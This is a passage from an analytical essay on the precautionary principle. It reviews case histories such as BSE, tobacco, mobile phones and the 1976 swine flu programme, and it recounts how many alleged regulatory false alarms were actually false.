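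Nobody surveyed how many of the cattle people were eating were infected but had no symptoms. Many scientists suspected that BSE came from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, but experiments to test whether scrapie could infect cattle did not begin until 1996. The agency calls the government's reassurances a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Finding no evidence of harm is reassuring only if somebody has done a study that would probably have detected it. American officials had the same evidence about scrapie in the 1970s and decided to keep affected animals out of food.

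In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain. The Scientific Alliance, a critic of the agency, notes in an article published by Cambridge Network that credible forecasts had been far higher. But officials in the 1980s could not have known that the toll would be relatively low.

### Short-term interests and organised doubt

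The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible to the farming industry first and consumers second, so better information might not have changed its decisions. Harremoës and colleagues think that lack of political will was an even more important cause of delay than lack of trusted information. That view fits poorly with the twelve lessons, most of which are about improving information.

The European Environment Agency reports that in virtually all the cases, businesses thought it profitable to carry on because most of the damage fell on other people. Governments could also be short-sighted. When California's fisheries agency recommended limits on sardine fishing in the 1930s, federal officials opposed them as a restraint on commerce, and the fishery later collapsed.

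Tobacco companies went further and deliberately spread doubt. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking was a cause. The companies could keep selling cigarettes as long as the question seemed unsettled. A 1969 internal memo from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson contains the words "Doubt is our product". The agency calculates that more than 40 years of research and public debate passed before governments acted on what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

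The industry used similar methods to defend itself over passive smoking. It promoted guidelines for "good epidemiological practice", which researchers at first welcomed as a way to raise standards. According to Grandjean, their purpose was to disqualify unwelcome results. Critics of such research often dismissed any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. Passive smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease by roughly a quarter, so no number of good studies would have convinced critics who applied that rule.

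The first passive-smoking study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), published in 1998, estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% reduction to a 44% increase. Because that range included no change in risk, the result was not statistically significant, and tobacco companies presented it as evidence of no risk. Grandjean recommends also looking at the upper end of such a range, since the study could not rule out a 44% increase. Later research confirmed the hazard.

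The tobacco documents are unusually clear evidence of intent. Industry funding is a reason to examine a study closely, but it is not evidence that a product is dangerous, because companies also defend safe products.

### Objections to the two volumes

The 2001 volume contains no false alarms, so it cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right. The European Environment Agency says that its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but that no suitable examples emerged. The 2013 volume added a chapter on false alarms, but the selection of the other cases is still biased towards real hazards.

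The editors also left climate change out of the 2001 volume to avoid controversy, as the environmental campaigner Meynen points out, so that first volume consists mainly of hazards that were already well established. This is less of a problem for its accounts of individual delays than for any claim about how common delays are. But to show that a supposed cause of delay matters, the editors would need to check whether it was absent when regulators acted promptly, and five precautionary cases are too few for that.

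Another objection is that many authors had taken part in the disputes they described. Joe Farman wrote about the ozone hole he had helped discover, and Peter Infante wrote about limits on benzene that his study had prompted. Two Greenpeace scientists helped write the chapter on TBT, the toxic ship paint. David Gee, who initiated the project and co-wrote the asbestos chapter, was a former director of the environmental campaign group Friends of the Earth.

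The agency responds that it wanted authors who had studied their cases extensively. It expected them to be objective, gave them common questions and had experts review their work. This only partly answers the objection, because reviewers can check what an author wrote more easily than they can notice what is missing. For example, Lennart Hardell, a Swedish cancer specialist, was the lead author of the mobile phone chapter, in which he and his co-authors dismiss several criticisms of Hardell's own studies as unfounded. A second author from the other side of the dispute would have been a better safeguard.

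The agency concedes that the 2001 authors, most of them technical experts with little background in economics, found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer. The agency argues that no single figure can capture all the pros and cons, but applying the decision rule p > C/H still requires a rough idea of C, the cost of acting, and the case studies contain much more about H, the harm prevented. Harremoës and colleagues accept that "over-precaution can also be expensive", through lost innovation and lost lines of scientific inquiry, but no case in the 2001 volume shows how expensive.

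The Scientific Alliance considers the 2013 volume "highly political" and quotes a preface that condemns inequality and the "adulation of wealth". Meynen makes the opposite complaint, that the agency draws weak conclusions from solid facts because it does not challenge the economic system. Neither the preface nor the volume's position on economic policy affects whether an individual case history is accurate.

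### Four open warnings from 2013

In 2013 scientists still disagreed about the dangers of mobile phones, neonicotinoid insecticides, bisphenol A and nanomaterials. The agency's warnings about these are a fairer test of its judgement than asbestos, because its editors did not know the outcome. Later evidence has weakened the warning about mobile phones, strengthened those about neonicotinoids and bisphenol A, and left the dangers of nanomaterials mostly unsettled.

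The agency issued a guarded warning about mobile phones and brain tumours in 2007, and IARC classified radiation from phones as a "possible" cause of cancer in 2011. Hardell, Carlberg and Gee, in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, called for precautions to reduce the head's exposure to it.

Hardell's first study, in 1999, found no overall link. Among people who had first used an analogue phone more than ten years earlier, the odds of a tumour were 1.2 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.59. Like IARC's first passive-smoking result, this was compatible with no effect or a substantial one. His later studies found much stronger associations. After more than ten years, the odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour, were 2.9 times as high on the side of the head where people held the phone. But these studies relied on patients or their relatives to recall years of phone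 use, and people looking for an explanation of an illness may exaggerate that use.

COSMOS, a study that recruited more than 250,000 people in several European countries, avoided much of this problem by following users over time and obtaining records from phone companies. Utrecht University's *Mobile phone users do not have a higher risk of brain tumours* reports that those who had spent the most hours on calls had no higher risk than others. Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS, cautions that the study had few cases of acoustic neuroma (a tumour of the nerve to the ear) and, to some extent, of meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining).

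Maria Feychting, who led the cancer research in COSMOS, had criticised Hardell's work since 1999, so neither side was new to the dispute. The better reason to trust her result is COSMOS's stronger design. Microwave News' *The Precarious Case* disputes a separate argument against the warning, that cancer registries show no sustained rise in brain tumours, and questions how complete the registries are. Missing records would distort a comparison of heavy and light users only if they were more common in one group. The warning is now considerably weaker, at least for glioma, although COSMOS cannot exclude effects that take several more decades to appear.

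Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues and reach its pollen and nectar. French beekeepers blamed Gaucho, which contains the neonicotinoid imidacloprid, for honeybee losses in the 1990s. In 2013 the EU restricted imidacloprid and two related chemicals on crops that attract bees. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2018 that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees, and the EU then banned all three outdoors.

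The evidence of harm is clearer for wild bees than for honeybees. In a Swedish field experiment published in 2015, there were fewer wild bees and bumblebee colonies grew less near treated oilseed rape, but honeybee colonies showed no significant harm. A larger experiment in 2017 found that exposed honeybee colonies were smaller after winter in Hungary, but not in Germany. The evidence behind the warning has grown stronger since 2013, although the insecticides are probably only one of several causes of honeybee losses.

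**Bisphenol A** (BPA) is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and can mimic oestrogen. Meynen reports that the Weinberg Group, a consultancy that had worked for the tobacco industry, took credit in 2005 for helping BPA producers avoid a stricter EU classification for reproductive toxicity. The EU adopted the stricter classification in 2016.

In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on immune cells in mice. It concluded that many Europeans exceeded the new limit. The EU banned BPA in most materials that touch food, with a deadline of July 2026 for most products. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with EFSA's method and calculated a limit 1,000 times higher. The evidence that BPA is hazardous has strengthened, but how much harm ordinary exposure does is still disputed.

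Nanomaterials are made of extremely small particles or fibres, and can behave differently from the same substance in larger pieces. The agency complained that EU research programmes on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology had spent only about 3% of their €28.5 billion on studying possible hazards.

Nanomaterials vary so much that it is hard to reach one verdict on them. Titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, contains some nanoparticles. In 2021 EFSA decided it could no longer consider the colouring safe to eat, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022, but British and Canadian regulators found the evidence unconvincing and left it on sale. The warning about carbon nanotubes has more support, because some are long, stiff fibres like those of asbestos. In 2014 IARC classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans, after it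 caused mesothelioma in rodents, but had too little evidence to classify the others.

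## How many alleged false alarms were really false?

The European Environment Agency's editors found no suitable false alarms for their 2001 volume, although critics of precaution had already published several books of alleged ones. Researchers have since checked many of the critics' examples, and few meet a strict definition of a regulatory false positive. But that definition excludes many alarms that were false in the ordinary sense, and about a third of the examples remain undecided.

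### Lists of unfounded scares

In *But is it true?*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1995) examined environmental alarms from the 1959 scare over herbicide residues in cranberries to global warming. According to a New York Times reviewer, he concluded that, apart from ozone depletion, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". These verdicts differ, since an unproven claim may still be correct and a negligible risk is real but too small to matter.

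Another list is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), by Lieberman and Kwon. The 2004 edition names 27 scares, including saccharin, DDT, mobile phones and the claim that vaccines cause autism. The council chose scares that had received widespread attention and had ended, so it left out breast implants, which were still in dispute.

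The council counts a warning as unfounded if the hazard was imaginary, if "a very small risk was exaggerated", or if nobody had compared the risk with the product's benefits. The last two can be good reasons to criticise a regulation, but they don't make the warning false. The council also interprets Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as forbidding any product whose risk cannot be ruled out, which is a much stronger rule than the one in the text.

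More recent lists have a similar problem. *Health Scares*, a review of psychological research, includes hormone replacement therapy, although some forms raise the risk of breast cancer. The review is about the gap between perceived and actual risk, so it can include real hazards that people overestimate.

None of these lists can show how often alarms are false. The council, for example, set out to collect unfounded scares, so it had no reason to count the warnings that proved right.

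### Mazur's 31 warnings

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, avoided this problem by using a list that someone else had compiled. He took 31 health warnings from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about technologies that caused public controversies in the United States. The warnings dated from 1948 to 1971, and Mazur judged each one with at least 30 years of hindsight. The cases he discussed at the Resources for the Future seminar *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, oral contraceptives and the flavour enhancer MSG.

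Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, according to a review of his book in a research institute's magazine, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. That makes 42% of them false alarms. He then looked for features that people could have noticed at the time and found two that separated the true warnings from the false ones:

- **Source.** Warnings that reached the news from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. No group can be right more than 100% of the time, so fewer than half of the warnings from officials and campaigners can have been true.
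- **Isolation.** Warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats.

Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were about as likely to be true as those that received routine coverage.

Mazur found these patterns in the same 31 cases he used to support them, so they need testing on other warnings. The first pattern may also be partly circular, because scientists at recognised institutions produced much of the later evidence used to judge which warnings were true. They may be slower to overturn their colleagues' findings than a campaigner's.

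There are also important exceptions. One is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about DDT and other pesticides. It would have failed both tests, because Carson was writing as a journalist for readers who already had the cranberry scare and thalidomide in mind. Another is Lucy Deane, a government inspector who reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. A regulator could reasonably use Mazur's signs to decide which warnings to investigate first, but not to dismiss a warning.

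A warning that proves false may still have been reasonable. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities, planning to compare tooth decay there with decay in other cities over ten years. Dentists who liked the early results pressed the Service to promote fluoridation immediately, and by 1951 the main American medical and dental associations had endorsed it. The evidence that fluoridation was safe consisted mostly of crude comparisons between towns with different natural fluoride levels. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, doubts that anyone would approve fluoridation today on the safety data available in 1951. Some opponents were fanatics, but others were scientists and doctors with sensible concerns about long-term exposure.

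### The 88 alleged false positives

Mazur asked whether warnings were true, regardless of what governments did about them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, asked how often regulators had acted against a hazard that did not exist. Hansen and Tickner also described the study and published the full list of cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection.

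The researchers searched publications and websites for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms". They also interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false positives. Most came from a few books, and Lieberman and Kwon's is a source for 28.

To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet both parts of a definition:

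1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected.

The phrase "high confidence" comes from the UN climate panel's scale, where it means a probability of 67% to 95%. Bans, restrictions and compulsory warning labels counted as regulation, but commissioning more research or adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern did not.

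For each case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and finally for articles in scientific journals. If the experts disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive, but made an exception if most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

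They sorted the cases into six categories. Counting the labels in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Reason for the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | PCBs |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Acrylamide in food |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulatory action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
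| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Another hazard remained | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Met both parts of the definition | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false positives were the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, US reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

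### How the categories affect the result

Classing a risk as real does not show that regulating it was justified. Wildavsky and other critics had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A US government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests, but it did find damage to some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner therefore correctly class acid rain as real, but that doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost. The study's definition of a false alarm also excludes overreactions to minor risks, which critics often complain about.

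The category of unregulated alarms excludes false alarms that did harm without regulatory action. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Much larger studies found no link, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their interpretation in 2004. Vaccination rates fell in Britain even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Precautionary regulation can't fairly be blamed for this scare, but any estimate of how often warnings are false should include it.

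Nitrites show why some of the trade-offs are poor examples of false alarms. They prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but can also form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. US regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they required meat processors to use less nitrite and add compounds such as vitamin C that block the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Lieberman and Kwon list nitrites among their unfounded scares, but they seem more like a real risk that regulators reduced without giving up protection against botulism.

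The "too narrow" category conflicts with the researchers' own definition, whose second part concerns only the risk originally suspected. If officials restrict a product because they suspect it causes one cancer, and it turns out to cause only another, the original suspicion was false, yet Hansen and Tickner would not count the case as a false positive. But they could not rule out risks to workers or from terrorism in the case of food irradiation, so they considered only the safety of consumers and called it a false positive. By the standard they applied to hair dyes, food irradiation would also have been "too narrow".

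The 67% threshold also keeps the number of false positives down, because a substance that is 60% likely to be harmless counts as undecided. If all 32 undecided cases had that probability, about 19 would be harmless. Hansen and Tickner set no matching numerical threshold for calling a risk real.

### What share were false?

Hansen and colleagues classified 4 of 88 alleged false alarms, or 5%, as really false, and concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle. But most of the other 84 cases are not known to be real hazards, so 5% is a misleading estimate of how often such allegations were correct.

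If we count only the 28 real risks and the 4 regulatory false positives, 4 of 32 alarms (13%) were false. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 15 of 43 (35%). The second figure is not far below Mazur's 42% and is closer to what he measured, since he also counted false warnings that led to no regulation.

The 35% is an upper bound for these 43 cases, because not all of the unregulated alarms were false. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, caused serious infections and several deaths. Its manufacturer stopped US sales in 1974 at the FDA's request. Tris, a flame retardant in children's nightclothes, caused tumours in laboratory animals, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned its use in children's clothing in 1977. A court overturned that ban on procedural grounds, but calling the case unregulated is still odd. If both count as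 real hazards, the share falls to 13 of 43, or 30%.

The 32 undecided cases could change the strict share more than any of these corrections. The share would be 4 out of 64 (6%) if all of them turned out to be real, and 36 out of 64 (56%) if all were regulatory false positives. The true figure must be below 56%, because regulators never acted on some of these alarms, but the range is still wide.

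The 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, so even a perfect classification would show only how many of the accusations were right, not how often precautionary regulation is mistaken. Some real hazards are on the list only because a critic wrongly dismissed them, and unnecessary regulations that nobody criticized in print are missing. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they did not count false negatives.

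They suggest several reasons for finding so few real false alarms. Some companies deliberately recruit experts to dispute evidence against their products, which could produce many mistaken claims of over-regulation. Regulators may also have concentrated on avoiding false positives, and agencies can be reluctant to acknowledge a hazard because the public will then expect action and the industry may fight back. Judicial review and cost-benefit analysis influence how much precaution agencies can take, and regulation is often too slow to respond quickly to uncertain hazards. These reasons are plausible, but the study didn't test any of them, and its strict definition of a false alarm is a simpler explanation for part of the result.

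### Cox's objection and the reply

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to test the precautionary principle against its record. But he argued that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm.

Some of Cox's examples concern how regulators estimate risk. Agencies often make deliberately cautious assumptions, so their figures are upper limits on the risk, and Cox objected to treating them as true values. He also objected to treating an association in a population study as proof of cause, or the lack of a known safe level as evidence of danger. In one case, the researchers had treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. Cox argued that a study using such criteria could miss false positives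 even if there were many.

His objection doesn't apply to every one of the 28 real risks. The evidence is strong for PCBs, radon, global warming, ozone depletion, and passive smoking as a cause of lung cancer. The objection is stronger for the benzene in Perrier mineral water, which was recalled in 1990. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but that alone doesn't show that the traces in the bottles were dangerous.

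If ten of the 28 cases should have been classed as undecided, the share of regulatory false positives would rise from 4 out of 32 (12.5%) to 4 out of 22 (18%). If all ten were regulatory false positives, it would be 14 out of 32 (44%). Cox's objection could change the result substantially, but only if many of the doubtful risks prove to be harmless, and a lack of proof that they are real is not evidence that they are harmless.

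Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. In the 2013 chapter, they concede that interpreting the evidence is partly subjective, that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that deciding whether a risk is real is partly a policy judgement. In their defence, they say that they published their criteria and labels so that others could repeat the analysis, and that 88 cases are enough to support the main finding. Publishing the labels was valuable, but the number of cases is a weaker defence, because a larger sample reduces random error without correcting the consistent bias that Cox alleged.

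The number of alarms judged false depends heavily on the criteria, as Mazur's cases show. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for seven of the alleged false positives, including MSG, mercury in fish and enzymes in laundry detergents, but count none of the seven as false. They class two as real, two as unregulated, one as undecided, one as "too narrow" and one as a trade-off.

### Checking the labels again

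Several of the labels look wrong today, and some were already doubtful in 2013.

The **Teflon** alarm was previously classed as undecided but now counts as real because of PFOA. In 2012 a panel of epidemiologists who had studied people living near DuPont's West Virginia plant reported probable links between PFOA and kidney and testicular cancer. IARC classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023. The danger comes mainly from contaminated drinking water and factory work, and much less from cooking with non-stick pans.

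**BSE** should also count as a real hazard, because there is strong evidence that it caused variant CJD in people. Hansen and Tickner list "BSE and vCJD" as undecided, although the agency's first volume had already presented BSE as a missed hazard.

**Cyclamate**, an artificial sweetener, is a good candidate for a fifth regulatory false positive. The US government banned it in 1969 after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. Reviews by the FDA in 1984 and the US National Academy of Sciences in 1985 found that cyclamate did not appear to cause cancer by itself, although the Academy wanted more research on whether it could promote tumours started by something else. The US ban is still in force. The EU allows cyclamate but limits daily intake because very large doses damage the testes of rats.

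**Silicone breast implants** are a less clear case. The FDA restricted them in 1992, when many women feared that leaking silicone caused autoimmune and connective-tissue diseases. The US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence of this in 1999, and the FDA lifted the restrictions in 2006. Researchers later linked implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma, and one manufacturer recalled its textured implants in 2019. Implants are probably a false positive under the study's definition, which considers only the original suspicion. But the FDA also had other reasons for restricting them, including poor data on how often they ruptured.

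The evidence on **MSG** is too weak to call it a real risk at ordinary doses. In a trial published in 2000, 130 people who believed they were sensitive to MSG took 5 grams of it without food, far more than a normal meal contains. More of them reacted to MSG than to a placebo, but the reactions were not serious and often did not recur when the researchers repeated the test. No major regulator has banned MSG, so it counts as an unregulated alarm.

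**Homocysteine**, an amino acid in the blood, is another doubtful example of a real risk. People with high levels have more heart disease, so researchers suspected that it damaged the arteries. A 2010 analysis of eight trials, with about 37,000 participants in total, found that B vitamins lowered homocysteine by about a quarter but did not significantly reduce heart attacks or other major vascular events. Lowering homocysteine may still have a small effect on strokes. Regulators had not restricted anything because of the suspected link, so this too is best treated as an unregulated alarm.

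**Fluoridated water** is now an undecided case by Hansen and Tickner's criteria. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. The recommended level in the United States is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme had too little evidence to determine whether that amount affects IQ. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025.

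The table shows the combined effect of these seven changes and of counting the Dalkon Shield and Tris as real.

| How to count | Original labels | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory false positives among all cases | 4 of 88 (5%) | 6 of 88 (7%) |
| Regulatory false positives among those and real risks | 4 of 32 (13%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Same, with unregulated alarms added as false | 15 of 43 (35%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

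The share of regulatory false positives rises slightly, while the broader share of false alarms stays the same. If breast implants remain undecided, the middle figure is 5 out of 35, or 14%. These nine cases are not a random sample of the 88, so we can't infer much from the changes about how many of the remaining labels are wrong.

Most of the changes rest mainly on evidence that was available before the 2013 chapter appeared. Hansen and Tickner were too reluctant to call the alarms over cyclamate, breast implants, MSG and homocysteine false, but they dismissed the alarms over BSE, the Dalkon Shield and Tris too readily, despite evidence of a real hazard.

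## What has mistaken or excessive precaution cost?

Hansen and Tickner think individual regulatory false positives are not expensive, which matters because even rare ones could do a lot of damage if they were. They describe the costs of their four cases as mainly economic, and suggest that officials can catch over-regulation quickly and that it affects relatively few people. The best documented of the four is a vaccination campaign against a flu pandemic that never came.

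### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, a crowded US Army base in New Jersey. Laboratories mostly found the season's usual strain, but five samples, including one from a soldier who died on 4 February, contained a new virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) report that the new virus hospitalised or killed 13 soldiers, and estimate from blood tests that it infected up to about 230 trainees. It disappeared from the base in February, and investigators never isolated it anywhere else during the outbreak.

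The virus had clearly passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many flu specialists also believed that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years and that one was nearly due. Dowdle (2006) explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that this supposed cycle depended on a misclassified strain from 1947. The actual gaps between pandemics from 1890 to 1968 were 28, 39 and 11 years.

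On 10 March an advisory committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review that the next health secretary commissioned, reports that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but did not discuss these figures. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it to everybody. David Sencer, the CDC's director, chaired the meeting and did not pursue the question.

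Sencer did have a deadline for making the vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. Farmers normally slaughtered the roosters at that point, and Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if they did so, production could not restart for several months. This deadline did not apply to injecting the vaccine, but Sencer's memo to the government treated making and injecting it as a single decision and allowed two weeks for it. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

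Another committee member, Reuel Stallones, described the reasoning to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table with four outcomes, depending on whether there was a pandemic and whether there was a programme. He saw avoidable harm to public health only in a pandemic without a programme, which amounts to assuming that unnecessary vaccination harms nobody.

President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for side effects, and Congress agreed in August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Investigators found no connection to the vaccine, and the states soon resumed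 it.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Other states reported more cases, and a CDC survey suggested that the risk was higher among vaccinated people. There was still no sign of a pandemic, so the government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine before the suspension.

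A 2022 review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, puts the increase at about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies 400 to 450 cases. In mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. If the same proportion of the extra cases were fatal, the vaccine killed about 25 people.

The federal health department spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner report that the government paid $83 million in compensation, and that legal and administrative expenses probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to about $100 million. Together, the programme and the lawsuits cost around $225 million, or roughly a dollar for every American.

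### Was the decision wrong on what was known then?

An economic analysis published the day before vaccination began gives most of the numbers needed for the decision rule p > C/H. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They used a 10% probability of an epidemic, which they had obtained from a panel of 15 experts that spring, so the expected loss was about $600 million. They estimated that buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 per person, or about $200 million for the whole country.

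Whether this was a good bargain depended on how many people took the vaccine. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost only if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. A Gallup poll had reported a month earlier that 53% of Americans intended to have it, and in the end about a fifth of the population did. At that uptake, even a perfect vaccine would have reduced the expected loss by only about $120 million, assuming it protected only those who received it, and the government spent about that much before the lawsuits.

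The programme looks better if we count lives. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so a 10% chance of a similar one means 7,000 expected deaths. Vaccinating a fifth of the population could have prevented up to 1,400 of them, while the side effect, which nobody had predicted, killed about 25 people.

But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited to use it. By early April, Dowdle writes, the Fort Dix outbreak was beginning to look like an isolated event. When British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

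Sencer and his staff had rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Experience supported them, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. The World Health Organization (WHO) chose to wait and see in 1976. Dehner (2010) argues in *WHO Knows Best* that if a pandemic had come, waiting would have failed as badly as it had in 1957 and 1968, because surveillance was too patchy in much of the world. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had pressed for immediate vaccination, still defended that position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006).

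The programme's speed is another argument against waiting. In its best week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have needed more than seven months to reach everyone. But a visible pandemic would surely have made people hurry, and officials in some sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months.

Ordering the vaccine in March was sound because it was inexpensive protection with a real deadline. Promising to inject everybody in the autumn, regardless of what happened over the summer, is much harder to defend. A reasonable compromise would have been to offer the vaccine first to those most likely to die of flu and store the rest, with a trigger for its release. Even Sencer and Millar concede that starting mass vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to "serious question and debate", though they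 still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

### How quickly did regulators correct their mistakes?

The other three false positives concerned an artificial sweetener, food treated with radiation to kill germs and pests, and a fungal disease of maize.

| Case | What officials feared | What they did | What corrected the error | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
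| Swine flu | A pandemic | Vaccinated over 40 million people in 1976 | No pandemic came, and a side effect appeared | 9 months |
| Southern corn leaf blight | A second ruined harvest | Had farmers plant more maize in 1971 | The 1971 harvest | One season |
| Food irradiation | Harm to people who ate the food | Withdrew approval for bacon in 1968 and stopped approving new uses | A WHO review in 1981 | 15 years |
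| Saccharin | Bladder cancer | Required a warning label from 1977 | Research on why rats developed tumours | 23 years |

A maize blight destroyed about 15% of the US crop in 1970. It returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had expected, but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. The extra maize planted as a precaution produced a glut and pushed down prices. Hansen and Tickner found too little literature to work out the cost.

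Worry about food irradiation was more reasonable than it now seems. The FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. When the agency later reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies, it judged only five sound enough to support safety on their own. It allowed irradiation of spices in 1983 and of many other foods afterwards.

According to Hansen and Tickner, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be two to three times the costs, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. The savings lost during the 15-year delay may have been smaller, because many shoppers refused to buy irradiated food even after it became legal. Better hygiene could also prevent some of the same infections.

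The FDA proposed banning saccharin in 1977 after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, but Canada banned saccharin as a food additive that year. Researchers eventually concluded that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people, which nobody could have known in 1977. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000, and Canada did not allow saccharin as an additive again until 2014.

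The claim that regulators quickly reverse false positives is therefore true of two cases out of four. It also fails for cyclamate, which the United States still bans. The warnings about swine flu and maize blight were predictions about a particular season, so the error was obvious by the end of it. A suspicion that a product causes cancer has no such deadline, and clearing the product can take decades of research. A regulator who lifts a restriction also gets little credit if the product is safe and much of the blame if it is not.

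A mistaken precaution can stay in place for years without doing much harm. The saccharin label lasted 23 years, but people who wanted the sweetener could still buy it. The swine flu programme lasted only nine months and killed people. The harm depended less on duration than on whether the measure left people a choice and whether it introduced a hazard of its own.

### Japan's reactor shutdown

Some of the largest estimated costs of precaution come from responses to real hazards, which a strict count of false positives excludes. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan to melt down. Over the next 14 months Japan shut down all its other reactors, and kept most of them closed for years. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose.

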